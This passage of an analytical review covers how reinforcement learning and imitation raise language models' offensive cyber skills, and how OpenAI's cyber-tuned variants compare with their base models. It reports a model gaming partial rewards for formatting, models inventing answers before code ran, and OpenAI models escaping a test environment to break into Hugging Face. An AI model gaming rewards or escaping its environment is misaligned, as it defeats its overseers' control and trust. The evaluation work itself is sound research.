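| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

The division makes rare outcomes count for more. It pushes the model strongly toward a lone success in eight attempts, and equally strongly away from a lone failure. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* leaves the division out. With rewards of 0 and 1, a lone success would then get +0.875 and each of four successes +0.5, a much smaller difference than with the division.

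In *Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025), where an agent runs many commands per attempt, the training software applies the attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote and ignores the text that the tools returned. If only three of an agent's twelve commands mattered, a success still makes all twelve more likely. Because the useless commands also appear in failed attempts, training comes to favor the useful ones, but only over many groups of attempts.

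Many versions also discourage the model from moving too far from where it started. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives the objective as maximizing the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*π<sub>θ</sub>* ‖ *π*<sub>ref</sub>)

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to task *x*. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the output probabilities of the model in training, *π<sub>θ</sub>*, have drifted from those of a reference model, *π*<sub>ref</sub>, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty for this drift. A large *β* protects the model's general abilities but also makes it harder for the model to learn behaviour that the reference model would rarely produce.

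### Why tasks must match the model

For a model that succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that eight attempts include both successes and failures, and so teach it something, is

1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>

The chance of getting a useful group is about 99% when the model succeeds half the time, 57% when it succeeds one time in ten, 8% at one in a hundred and less than 1% at one in a thousand. It falls in the same way for tasks that are too easy, so a model that succeeds 99% of the time also gets a useful group only 8% of the time.

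*CyAgent*, a Stanford project report by Katherine Li, shows how training can fail when tasks are too hard. Li trained a 3B model on the first subtask of a Cybench challenge, and none of about 80 attempts succeeded. With a clearer prompt and eight hours of training, about 350 more attempts also failed, as did every attempt on two other challenges. The model often ran every command it needed but then failed to state the answer. Li used a different algorithm from GRPO, but GRPO would also have failed without any successful attempts.

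In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) avoided this by training only on easy tasks. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with a program that generates 50 types of cryptography challenge, with new keys and flags each time. The model made its attempts in groups of eight and could write and run Python code. It earned 1.0 for the correct flag and up to 0.8 for formatting its answer properly, making a valid request to run code, and writing code that ran without errors.

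In early trials with harder tasks, the model learned to collect the rewards for good form and stopped pursuing the flag. This happens because, under GRPO, if no attempt in a group finds the flag, their rewards differ only for form, so training can reinforce only better form.

Partial rewards work better when they measure progress on the task itself. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) rewards milestones on the way to reproducing a known software flaw. Developers can also choose tasks to suit the model. *CyberFactory* (2026) turns public vulnerability records into training tasks and calibrates their difficulty for this purpose. But developers usually begin with imitation, because it can raise a model's success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

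### What imitation and reinforcement each add

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* measures both stages on the same test. The researchers wrote programs that generate practice Linux machines with weaknesses from ten families, such as reused passwords and misconfigured scheduled jobs. They trained a 4B model on these machines, then tested it ten times on each of 12 fixed scenarios, with 20 rounds per run to gain root access.

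The original model succeeded in 40.8% of the 120 runs. Imitation raised this to 79.2% and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93.3%, so most of the gain came from imitation. A 14B model from the same family, without this training, succeeded in 51.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every run, but the small trained model more often obtained root within five rounds, in 78.3% of runs compared with 66.7% for Claude.

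Kong and colleagues found almost the opposite. They started with more than 500 published walkthroughs of practice break-ins and an 8B model. In offline reinforcement learning, the model proposed the next command in a walkthrough and earned more the closer it came to what the expert had typed, but nothing ran. In online reinforcement learning, it worked on live InterCode-CTF challenges and earned most of its reward for finding the flag. The researchers tested different combinations on AutoPenBench, a suite of penetration-testing tasks, and on Cybench. The table gives the number of tasks that each version solved at least once in three attempts:

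| Training | AutoPenBench (33 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 |
| Imitation of walkthroughs | 1 | 3 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 3 | 5 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 3 | 4 |
| Offline, then online | 8 | 6 |

Imitation solved no additional tasks and lowered the share of subtasks completed on both suites. The offline stage did better with the same walkthroughs, which suggests that they contained something useful that imitation did not extract.

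The quality of the examples may explain the disagreement between the two studies. The walkthroughs recorded experts' actions but not their reasoning, so Kong and colleagues had another language model invent a plausible thought for each command. The 4B model learned from a teacher that had worked on the same kind of machine with the same tools and produced its reasoning during the attempt. Neither group tried the other's kind of data, so this is only a likely explanation.

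The results suggest that reinforcement learning often brings some improvement to a model that has already learned the basics. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) also found improvements when reinforcement learning followed imitation, though its model answers analytical questions about security rather than breaking into systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes, citing Pentest-R1, that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces the strongest gains, but this is too general because imitation produced most of the gain in privilege escalation.

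### New skill or steadier use of old skill

Researchers could test whether training taught new techniques or made existing ones more reliable by giving the original model hundreds of attempts at each task. If it eventually solves everything the trained model solves, training has mainly improved its reliability. None of these studies ran this test, but several recorded enough of the models' behaviour to give a partial answer.

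The gain in the cryptography study looks mostly like improved reliability. Muzsai and colleagues report that training raised Pass@8 from 0.35 to 0.88 on newly generated tasks, but their results table implies a starting score of 0.10. The larger gain, from 0.10 to 0.88, may compare two different tests, because 0.10 is also the untrained model's score on a test set of mixed difficulty, while they describe the scores after training as results on easy tasks.

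Even the rise from 0.35 to 0.88 requires less improvement than it seems to. If all tasks were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would only have to rise from about 5% to 23%. After training, the model solved only 24% of the tasks in at least five of its eight attempts. The researchers also found that the untrained model often wrote working code and then made up an answer without waiting for the code to run. They penalized this during training, and a model that stops doing it will find more flags without knowing any more cryptography.

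Lbath and colleagues found that models of different sizes improved for different reasons. Before training, their 12B model kept editing programs without checking whether the edits worked. It tested a repair in only 20.7% of tasks, and training raised this to 82.7%. Its success rate on tasks where it tested a repair hardly changed, so it had learned to check its work but had not become better at repairing software. The 31B model already tested its repairs in 92.7% of tasks before training. Its success rate when it tested a repair rose by 10.1 points, which looks more like a gain in skill.

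The 31B model's task-by-task results support this reading. After training, it solved 109 tasks, including 79 of the 87 it had solved before. Its teacher had solved 20 of the 30 new ones but not the other ten. These counts appear to come from one run per model, so the original model might have solved some of those ten on another try. The smallest model had less capacity for new abilities. With the same teacher, it went from solving nine tasks to solving 14, but the 14 included none of the original nine.

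In privilege escalation, *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* reports that the untrained 4B model's success rate fell from 42.1% with a detailed prompt to 21.7% with a minimal one, while the fully trained model's rate stayed between 88.3% and 91.7% with every prompt. Training therefore partly taught the model to do things that the original did only when told. The reinforcement stage also made it faster. After imitation alone, the model often ran out of rounds in two scenarios because it tested too few passwords or did not finish a long attack in time. Reinforcement learning fixed both problems.

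### Transfer from trained to untrained tasks

Ten of the 12 privilege-escalation scenarios belonged to families that the 4B model had practised, though with different programs, passwords and file locations. After both stages of training, it solved all ten in every run. The researchers withheld one family from training, in which the agent must break out of a container, a walled-off environment, and take control of the host machine. The model succeeded in none of ten runs after imitation and in two of ten after reinforcement learning. In the failed runs it recognized the weakness but could not complete the attack. Gemma 4 31B, which had received none of this training, succeeded in all ten runs. This is limited evidence from one family, but it suggests that broad knowledge from general training can matter more than practice on related tasks.

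*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* compared four reward designs. With all of them, success on new practice machines peaked and then fell as training continued, while success on the training machines stayed high. The largest drop, from 90% to 75%, came with a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, which seems to have taught the model to try familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. With a smaller bonus for using less computing time, success fell only from 90% to 87%.

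Muzsai and colleagues tested their model on two outside suites: picoCTF, with 120 challenges of many kinds, and AICrypto, with 135 multiple-choice questions. They trained three versions, and transfer depended on whether the training tasks came with hints. The table gives Pass@8, with the change from the untrained model in brackets:

| Training | New generated tasks | picoCTF | AICrypto |
|---|---|---|---|
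| No hints | 0.88 | 0.08 (+0.01) | 0.03 (−0.01) |
| Hints throughout | 0.90 | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.04 (0.00) |
| Hints first, then none | 0.90 | 0.18 (+0.11) | 0.19 (+0.15) |

The three versions scored almost the same on the kind of task they had practised, so that score did not predict which version would improve on other kinds. The version trained without hints, which produced the 0.88, barely improved on other tasks. The gain on picoCTF is about 13 challenges, which is more impressive than it looks because 95 of the 120 included files that the agent could not handle efficiently.

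The AICrypto result is weaker. If each question has one correct answer among eight options, a model guessing at random will be right at least once in eight attempts about 66% of the time. All three versions scored far below that. The best one probably got better at giving a usable answer, and the result is weak evidence of how much cryptography it knew.

Training on C and C++ also helped models fix flaws in other languages. Lbath and colleagues trained only on programs in those two languages, then tested the models on 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python. Scores rose for all six combinations of student and teacher. With GPT-5.4-mini as teacher, the 12B model rose from 3.9% to 12.8% and the 31B model from 12.2% to 14.8%. The 12B model, which gained more, had learned to test its repairs, which is useful in any language.

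### Small tests and possible leaks

Many of these results rest on few tasks. Pentest-R1's gain on Cybench was three tasks out of 40, which could easily be luck. Its gain of seven out of 33 on AutoPenBench is more convincing. Repeating runs, as in the privilege-escalation study, shows how reliably a model solves a scenario, but that study's 120 runs cover only 12 scenarios. A model that solves 11 of them every time will score above 90%, no matter how many other attacks it can't carry out.

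The studies also took very different precautions against leaks between training and testing. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* took the most. It barred the test's programs, passwords and file locations from the practice machines, then searched the training trajectories for them and found none. It also chose the model version and reward design without looking at the test. Generated cryptography tasks have new flags that no model can remember, but the "unseen" tasks are new examples of a familiar type.

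Zhuo and colleagues removed three challenges that also appeared in their test suites. But the suites come from old public contests, so Qwen3 may have been trained on solutions before the experiment. This would help both versions of the model, which somewhat limits the bias in the comparison, unless the experiment's training made the model better at using solutions it had memorized. Checking only for flags can also let through trajectories that contain shortcuts, as the study of how agents obtain flags showed.

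Pentest-R1's walkthroughs may overlap with Cybench. Kong and colleagues took some of the walkthroughs from Hack The Box, a company that runs practice targets and contests, and Cybench contains challenges from one of the company's contests. Their paper describes no check for overlap.

None of the tests of attacking skill included a secure target. Every machine in the privilege-escalation test had a weakness that led to root, so an agent could succeed by trying everything it knew. A professional tester must avoid reporting false vulnerabilities and stop when there is nothing to find, but the researchers point out that they did not measure either ability.

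### Larger models and real software

Some experiments in 2026 moved on to larger models and real flaws. *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026), the largest of these experiments, fine-tuned three models of 27B to 122B parameters on 164,269 trajectories and reported average improvements of 23.76% on CyberGym and 10.49% on CTF tasks.

Du and colleagues trained a 35B model to read a CyberGym task and write a short strategy covering where to look, what kind of input to build and how to check the result. A second model, which they did not train, carries out the strategy. They trained the planner on 260 tasks, first by imitation and then with GRPO, and tested it on 200 others. They split the tasks at random rather than by software project, so the planner may have trained on some of the programs in the test.

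With GPT-5.5 carrying out the plans, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 47 |
| Eight independent attempts | 126 |
| Repeated attempts, revising the strategy after each failure | 154 |
| Trained planner, up to eight attempts with feedback | 169 |

Most of the 122-task difference between the first and last rows comes from trying again and using feedback. The closest measure of what training added is the difference between the third and last rows, which is 15 tasks, or 7.5 percentage points. The planner helped weaker models more, raising GPT-5.4 mini from 45.0% to 60.0% and GLM 5.1 from 58.5% to 71.0%. Training didn't change the models that carried out the attacks, so they must already have been able to carry out attacks that they were failing to choose.

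In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They removed its refusals and trained it by reinforcement learning on high-school, college and uncategorized CTF challenges. To estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it, they used OpenAI's best internal methods and assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They then tested it on professional-level challenges held out of training and on five simulated networks.

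The trained model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High for cybersecurity. This comparison sets an upper limit on how far the training could have taken gpt-oss-120b but does not measure how much the model improved. The researchers also briefly tried imitation and better harnesses and found them "minimally effective".

They had not expected a dramatic change, because gpt-oss-120b had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. Such a model has probably learned to wait for its code to run, check its work and finish within its budget. Much of the small models' improvement came from learning these habits, so their results probably overstate what the same training would add to a leading model.

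## Tuned and untuned models compared by their developers

Most of the public evidence on what cyber training adds to a leading model comes from OpenAI. The company released four cyber-tuned variants in 2026 and published scores for several of them alongside scores for the general models it tuned them from.

### What OpenAI trained each variant to do

OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April. It previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and released the full version soon afterwards, then released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August and GPT-6 Cyber in November. Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that the newest variant, like the first, is available only to customers who apply and are approved.

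According to tokenfeed's *openai gives security researchers a model that actually hacks*, a brief second-hand report, OpenAI said the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was no smarter than the standard GPT-5.5, only less reluctant. The report describes how the models behaved at three levels of access. The standard model refused to write a working exploit for a known flaw, a middle tier wrote and documented the exploit, and GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the attack on a test server and took it over. If OpenAI is right, these results differed only because of the models' willingness to comply.

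By August, OpenAI was aiming for more skill as well as fewer refusals. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, to improve at specialized tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains, in which one exploit makes the next possible.

The November variant, based on GPT-6 Astra, added a third aim, which was to keep the model within scope. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, quotes OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace on a part of the training that simulated a real incident, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and code. Wallace said the company wanted the model to follow instructions about what it should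 and should not touch.

These descriptions cover the goals of the training but very little of the method. The August announcement doesn't disclose how many tasks GPT-5.6-Cyber trained on, where they came from, whether the model learned by imitation or reinforcement, or how much computing power the training used. The system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for the GPT-5.6 preview is also general, describing the training data as "diverse datasets". OpenAI promised to publish a separate card for GPT-5.6-Cyber later.

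Without these details, outsiders can't tell how closely the training resembled the tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber improved on "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for". This probably means kinds of task rather than the test questions themselves. Even so, models in the open experiments sometimes improved greatly at the kind of task they had practised and hardly at all at others. Johnson also reproduces an OpenAI diagram of the training flow for keeping GPT-6 in scope on ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into exploits. If GPT-6 Cyber practised on similar tasks, its ExploitGym score is a weaker guide to its skill at other attacks.

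Customers' own work is another possible source of training data, and OpenAI's plans to use it caused a dispute in the autumn. Daybreak Blue is the company's programme for defenders who use general models. OpenAI told its users that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users objected that OpenAI would be training a competitor on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, then told Johnson that customers could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data to prevent abuse. The difference between training and preventing abuse matters commercially because records of professionals solving real security problems would be excellent training material.

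### How much more willing the variants are

OpenAI built an internal test of willingness, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, which measures how often a model responds to requests for exploit chains, ways around login checks, privilege escalation and other advanced security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reported the results for the August models.

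| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with outer screening | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without outer screening | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outer screening made almost no difference, because Sol itself refused nearly all the requests the screening would have blocked. Training did make a difference, though GPT-5.5-Cyber still refused or failed to complete more than four in ten requests. OpenAI says security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

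The test is a poor measure of how often Sol refuses ordinary security work. OpenAI created it to measure the reduction in refusals, so it concentrates on requests that a general model would decline. The company still recommends Sol without screening as the starting point for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code and responding to break-ins.

One published example is a request for a complete tool that bypasses a Mac's protection for stored credentials and reads data saved by a browser. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused. The request doesn't mention a client or permission, so it could have come from either a security tester or a thief.

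OpenAI describes the test as measuring whether a model will respond, so the 95.0% completion rate may include exploits that don't work. The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or explain how OpenAI decided what counted as completed. Even so, the rise from 2.0% to 95.0% would still be large after correcting for any plausible grading error.

These refusal rates can't be carried over to other tests. Sol scored about 30% on ExploitGym, so it must have attempted at least that share of the tasks, whereas a 98% refusal rate would have capped its score at 2%. It probably refuses less often when given a practice target with a defined flaw, because that resembles legitimate work more than a bare request for an attack tool does. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the effect of refusals separately for each suite.

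### Tuned and untuned scores on ExploitGym

ExploitGym scores are available for both the base model and its cyber variant in each of the last three generations. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports both GPT-5.5 scores, which come from a single launch. For the two later generations, OpenAI published the base models' scores when it launched Astra in September. The variants' scores come from the November launch, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders* (2026).

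| Base model and variant | Base score | Variant score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |

Scores in different rows may not be comparable. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber, but the table seems to show the opposite because OpenAI had changed the test. Its August results came from a new internal implementation that ran in isolated, security-hardened environments with strict monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

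The new implementation seems to have lowered scores substantially. If GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1% came from it, GPT-5.5-Cyber must score below 32.1% on it, at least seven points less than at its own launch. That drop would be larger than GPT-6 Cyber's gain from tuning. The new environments may have closed off shortcuts or blocked legitimate methods, and the published scores aren't enough to tell which.

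Wang and colleagues, who created ExploitGym, had also recorded a lower score for GPT-5.5. Their main result works out to 13.4%, about half OpenAI's figure.

The GPT-6 pair is safer to compare because OpenAI published both scores after the August change, although they come from separate launches two months apart. According to the GPT-5.6 preview card, OpenAI takes comparison scores from recent snapshots of older models, and these scores may vary slightly from earlier published values. That variation would hardly matter for a 13.6-point difference, but it could account for most of a 1.8-point one.

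Chance could also account for some of the differences. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, the differences amount to about 122 tasks for GPT-5.5, 16 for GPT-5.6 and 55 for GPT-6. For scores in this range, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far it would typically stray by luck) is about 2.2 percentage points, if the tasks are independent and each model's result comes from a separate sample. The GPT-5.5 difference is about six times as large as this and the GPT-6 difference more than two and a half times, so luck is an unlikely explanation for either. The GPT-5.6 difference is smaller than one standard error and could easily be luck. Comparing each pair of models task by task would be more precise but requires results for individual tasks.

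### Refusals and effort as other explanations

Even a real difference in scores may not be a difference in skill. Suppose that a variant attempts every task, while its base model refuses some and is otherwise equally good. The share of tasks that the base model would have to refuse to produce the whole difference is

1 − (base score / variant score)

To lose this many points, the base model would have to refuse 34% of tasks for GPT-5.5, 6% for GPT-5.6 and 13% for GPT-6. The calculation assumes that the refused tasks are as hard as the rest. If the base model mostly refuses hard tasks, which it would often have failed anyway, it would have to refuse more tasks to lose the same number of points.

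A refusal rate of 13% is plausible for Astra, since its predecessor, Sol, completed almost none of the requests in OpenAI's completion-rate test. OpenAI says it ran Astra without production safeguards. That removes the outer screening, but the model itself may still have refused some requests.

OpenAI addresses this objection in its announcement of GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson quotes the company as saying that the variant outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". This is the right comparison because it covers tasks that both models attempt, and it is good reason to think that tuning added some skill. But the variant may have done no better, or even worse, on the remaining tasks, and the statement doesn't include the size of the improvement. A table of refusals, attempts and successes for each suite would show where the variant improved and by how much.

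Some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage in the August results may also come from longer reasoning. OpenAI ran every model at its highest publicly available reasoning level, but GPT-5.6-Cyber tended to reason at greater length than Sol and used more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores on cyber tasks keep rising with larger token budgets.

A tendency to work longer can be a real benefit of training. Small models in the open experiments improved partly by learning not to stop early. But a customer who could get the same result by giving Sol a larger budget wouldn't need a specialized model. OpenAI could check this with the method it used in its GPT-5.6 preview card, where it plotted performance at several levels of reasoning effort instead of reporting one score. Plotting the performance of the base model and the variant against the number of tokens used would show whether the variant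 does better with the same number of tokens.

### Comparisons that leave out the base model

Some of the most impressive figures for the variants don't isolate the effect of tuning. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same research harness. Sol is the base model of the previous variant, so the nearly sixfold increase combines any effect of tuning with everything that changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.

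The ExploitGym scores give a rough idea of how such an increase might divide between the change of model and cyber tuning. The score rose by 18.2 points from Sol to GPT-6 Cyber. About two-thirds of that rise, 12.1 points, came from moving from Sol to Astra without cyber tuning, and the rest came from moving from Astra to its tuned variant. Astra also beat the older tuned variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, by about ten points. The Linux increase may divide differently, since that test used other flaws and another harness. OpenAI would need to report how many of the same Linux flaws Astra could exploit to show whether it does.

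Customer reports have the same problem. OpenAI quotes Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, who had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. He said it took less than a day to do jobs that earlier models had failed to do in several weeks of on-and-off attempts. Atkinson is an expert in this field, and he credited the model with better reasoning about what makes an exploit possible and with fewer unnecessary refusals. But OpenAI chose the testimonial, and the "earlier models" may not include Sol, the most relevant alternative.

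OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find new flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. This shows that the variant can do useful work on heavily studied software, but the announcement doesn't include Sol's results on the same code.

### Improvements on other suites

GPT-5.5-Cyber also beat its base model, GPT-5.5, on two other suites. It scored 85.6% to GPT-5.5's 81.8% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can trigger known flaws. On SEC-bench Pro, another difficult security suite, it scored 69.8% to GPT-5.5's 63.1%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

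The CyberGym difference is only 3.8 points partly because the base model had little room to improve. It failed 18.2% of the tasks and the tuned variant failed 14.4%, about a fifth fewer. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded on about 50% more tasks than the base model. Training that focused on developing exploits could explain this pattern. So could a base model that triggers crashes when asked but often refuses to build working attacks, which are the more sensitive request.

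OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber on zero-day discovery with an internal set of open-source projects. The model received the current release of a project and had to develop a demonstration with the greatest possible impact, then write up its findings. Graders considered the severity and impact of the findings, the quality of the write-up, and calibration (how accurately the model judged severity). A model that calls every harmless crash critical would lose credit and waste the time of maintainers who act on its reports.

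GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than Sol without outer screening. OpenAI attributes this to the variant's specialized training, which may be correct. The test combines severity, calibration and writing in a single score, so it doesn't show which of them improved. As with the other tests, the variant may also have attempted more of the task.

OpenAI reported that Astra, the newest base model, scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for Sol. A variant of Astra with further training therefore can't score higher. It could still reach the same results with fewer tokens, which would be useful to customers but would not appear in the score.

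### Where GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse

OpenAI also published two results in which GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, which show that tuning doesn't improve everything. OpenAI sells the variant, so it has little reason to invent such results.

The first was an internal test called Vulnerability Discovery and Report Writing. The agent receives a software project with at least one known flaw and an open-ended instruction to look for vulnerabilities. It earns points for finding severe, actionable flaws, known or new, showing that they work, and submitting a good report. Sol scored highest, ahead of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which beat GPT-5.5-Cyber.

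OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. This is plausible, since training that rewards only a working demonstration does little to improve a model's written reports. But OpenAI's explanation doesn't fit easily with the zero-day test, where the write-up also counted and GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol. The two tests may weight writing differently, or GPT-5.6-Cyber may also have been slightly worse at open-ended searching.

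OpenAI could separate these possibilities by grading discovery and writing independently, or by having one model write up both models' findings. If Sol's advantage disappeared, the variant would have a writing problem, which an extra instruction or a second model might fix. If the advantage remained, tuning would have weakened discovery itself, a more serious loss for a product meant for vulnerability researchers.

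The second loss was on ExploitBench, in which agents must develop flaws in V8 into full exploits. In the standard setting of 300 turns, Sol without outer screening scored higher and used tokens more efficiently. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap narrowed.

The variant's tendency to work longer probably explains part of this. A model that explores more possibilities before committing to one can run out of turns, and doubling the limit lets it finish some of its attempts. But GPT-5.6-Cyber still did worse than Sol with the extra turns. The result also suggests that Sol's refusals don't explain every difference between the two models, because Sol did better on one of the most sensitive kinds of task.

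These losses and the small ExploitGym difference suggest that GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of Sol that refuses far less often and is better at some tasks and worse at others. OpenAI similarly found that the model had improved on some of the tasks it was trained for, but not enough to change its risk rating.

### Irregular's outside comparison

The outside evaluator Irregular compared GPT-6 Cyber with the untuned Astra on FrontierCyber, Irregular's suite of attacks on real phones, databases and other systems. GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges (31.3%), and Astra solved 96 (33.3%).

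A difference of six challenges is too small to show that either model is stronger. If the two results came from separate samples of challenges, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.9 percentage points, almost twice the observed difference of 2.1. The data would then be compatible with the variant being anywhere from about 10 points worse than Astra to 5.5 points better.

Both models faced the same challenges, so a better method is to look only at those that one model solved and the other failed. We can't tell from Irregular's totals how many there were, but Astra solved six more of them than GPT-6 Cyber. If the split was six to zero, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only 3% of the time, which would be some evidence that Astra was better. The probability would be 7%, above the usual 5% threshold, if the split was seven to one, and nearly half if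 it was 26 to 20. Two models almost certainly differ on more than a handful of 288 difficult challenges, so the result is best read as a tie.

The tie on FrontierCyber doesn't rule out a modest gain from tuning. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber solved about 14% more tasks than Astra. The same relative gain on FrontierCyber would have been about 14 extra challenges, or 4.8 percentage points, which is consistent with the data. But Irregular's result makes a large general gain unlikely.

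FrontierCyber is large enough to detect a big change. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with its predecessor, Sol, on an earlier version of the suite with 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. The difference of 23 percentage points is nearly six times its standard error. Untuned Astra's improvement over Sol was far larger than any improvement cyber tuning could plausibly have made to Astra in the later test.

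The September results also show how uncertain the suite's difficulty bands are. Sol solved 14% of the challenges Irregular had predicted would be Easy, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively, so it also did better on Hard than on Medium. Neither model solved any Elite challenge. Counts of solved challenges are therefore more reliable than claims that a model has reached a particular band.

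The results may also differ because the tests measure different work. On ExploitGym, the agent starts with a known flaw, while on FrontierCyber it often has to find one before it can build an exploit. Suppose a model finds a flaw in 40% of challenges and exploits it successfully in 80% of those cases, so that it solves 32% overall. Raising the exploitation rate to 90% would raise the total to 36%, but a fall in the discovery rate from 40% to 36% would cancel nearly all of this gain. Training that improves exploitation but slightly weakens searching could therefore produce a clear gain on ExploitGym and a tie on FrontierCyber.

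Riley reports that Irregular judged the two models broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. This could matter a great deal in practice, because complete attacks and professional penetration tests both require an agent to plan, recover from errors and use earlier results. Training on long trajectories could teach these abilities without improving the model at any single step.

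Astra was already strong on such tasks. In Irregular's September test, Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27% on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete operations. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Because there are only ten, a variant could raise its average considerably by becoming more reliable in two or three.

Among the shorter tasks, Astra succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's network-attack tasks and its vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, which left little room for improvement. On evasion, which concerns avoiding detection, its success rate was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. Comparing Astra with its variant on the evasion tasks would therefore be more informative than another average over the whole suite.

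Neither GPT-6 Cyber nor Astra got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges, according to Riley. Irregular had found the same limit for Astra in September. Tuning may have brought GPT-6 Cyber closer to succeeding, but a count of complete successes wouldn't show this because both models would score zero.

### Google and Anthropic

Comparable evidence from other leading developers is harder to find. Google gave vetted defenders first access to its general model Gemini 4 Argon in September, and Anthropic reorganized its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers a week later. In Riley's account, both are arrangements for access, and he mentions no separately tuned model at either company. Giving a security team early access to a model, or loosening the classifiers around it, doesn't show how the model performs before and after training.

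Comparisons between companies can't replace a developer's comparison of its own tuned and untuned models, because different companies' models also differ in pretraining, general post-training and size. At the launch of GPT-5.5-Cyber, Neowin and Machine Heart both highlighted its lead over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, 85.6% to 83.8%. The untuned GPT-5.5 had scored 81.8%, so tuning was enough to change the order. But the lead is small, and a change of harness can shift CyberGym scores by more than 1.8 points. Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 model scored higher there than either GPT-5.5-Cyber or Mythos 5, although cyber tasks made up only a small share of its reinforcement learning.

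## How much offensive skill comes from general training

Cyber tuning raised the ExploitGym scores of OpenAI's two latest model generations by only a few points. Another way to judge how much tuning matters is to compare tuned models with general models, which developers do not market as security specialists. If general models improve at attacking as fast as tuned models, cyber tuning cannot be the main source of offensive skill. Their improvement could come from better coding, working alone for longer, larger budgets during tests, or security tasks that developers put into general training without disclosing them.

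### Scores of general models since 2025

GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's CTF challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI published these figures four months before it released its first cyber-tuned variant. The Codex models are its versions for programming, so the most likely explanation is that training for coding and long tasks also improved performance on CTF challenges.

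The rise is less dramatic than it looks. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of public evidence by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, OpenAI reports pass@12 on this test, which counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If all the challenges were equally hard, the success rate per attempt would only have to rise from 2.6% to 11.2% to produce the reported increase.

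OpenAI has since replaced these challenges because its models were solving nearly all of them. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new set of 63, which OpenAI chose because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them even with a lot of compute. GPT-5.6 Sol, released about five months after GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 96.7% on the new set. But the challenges are public, so their solutions are more likely to be in a newer model's training data.

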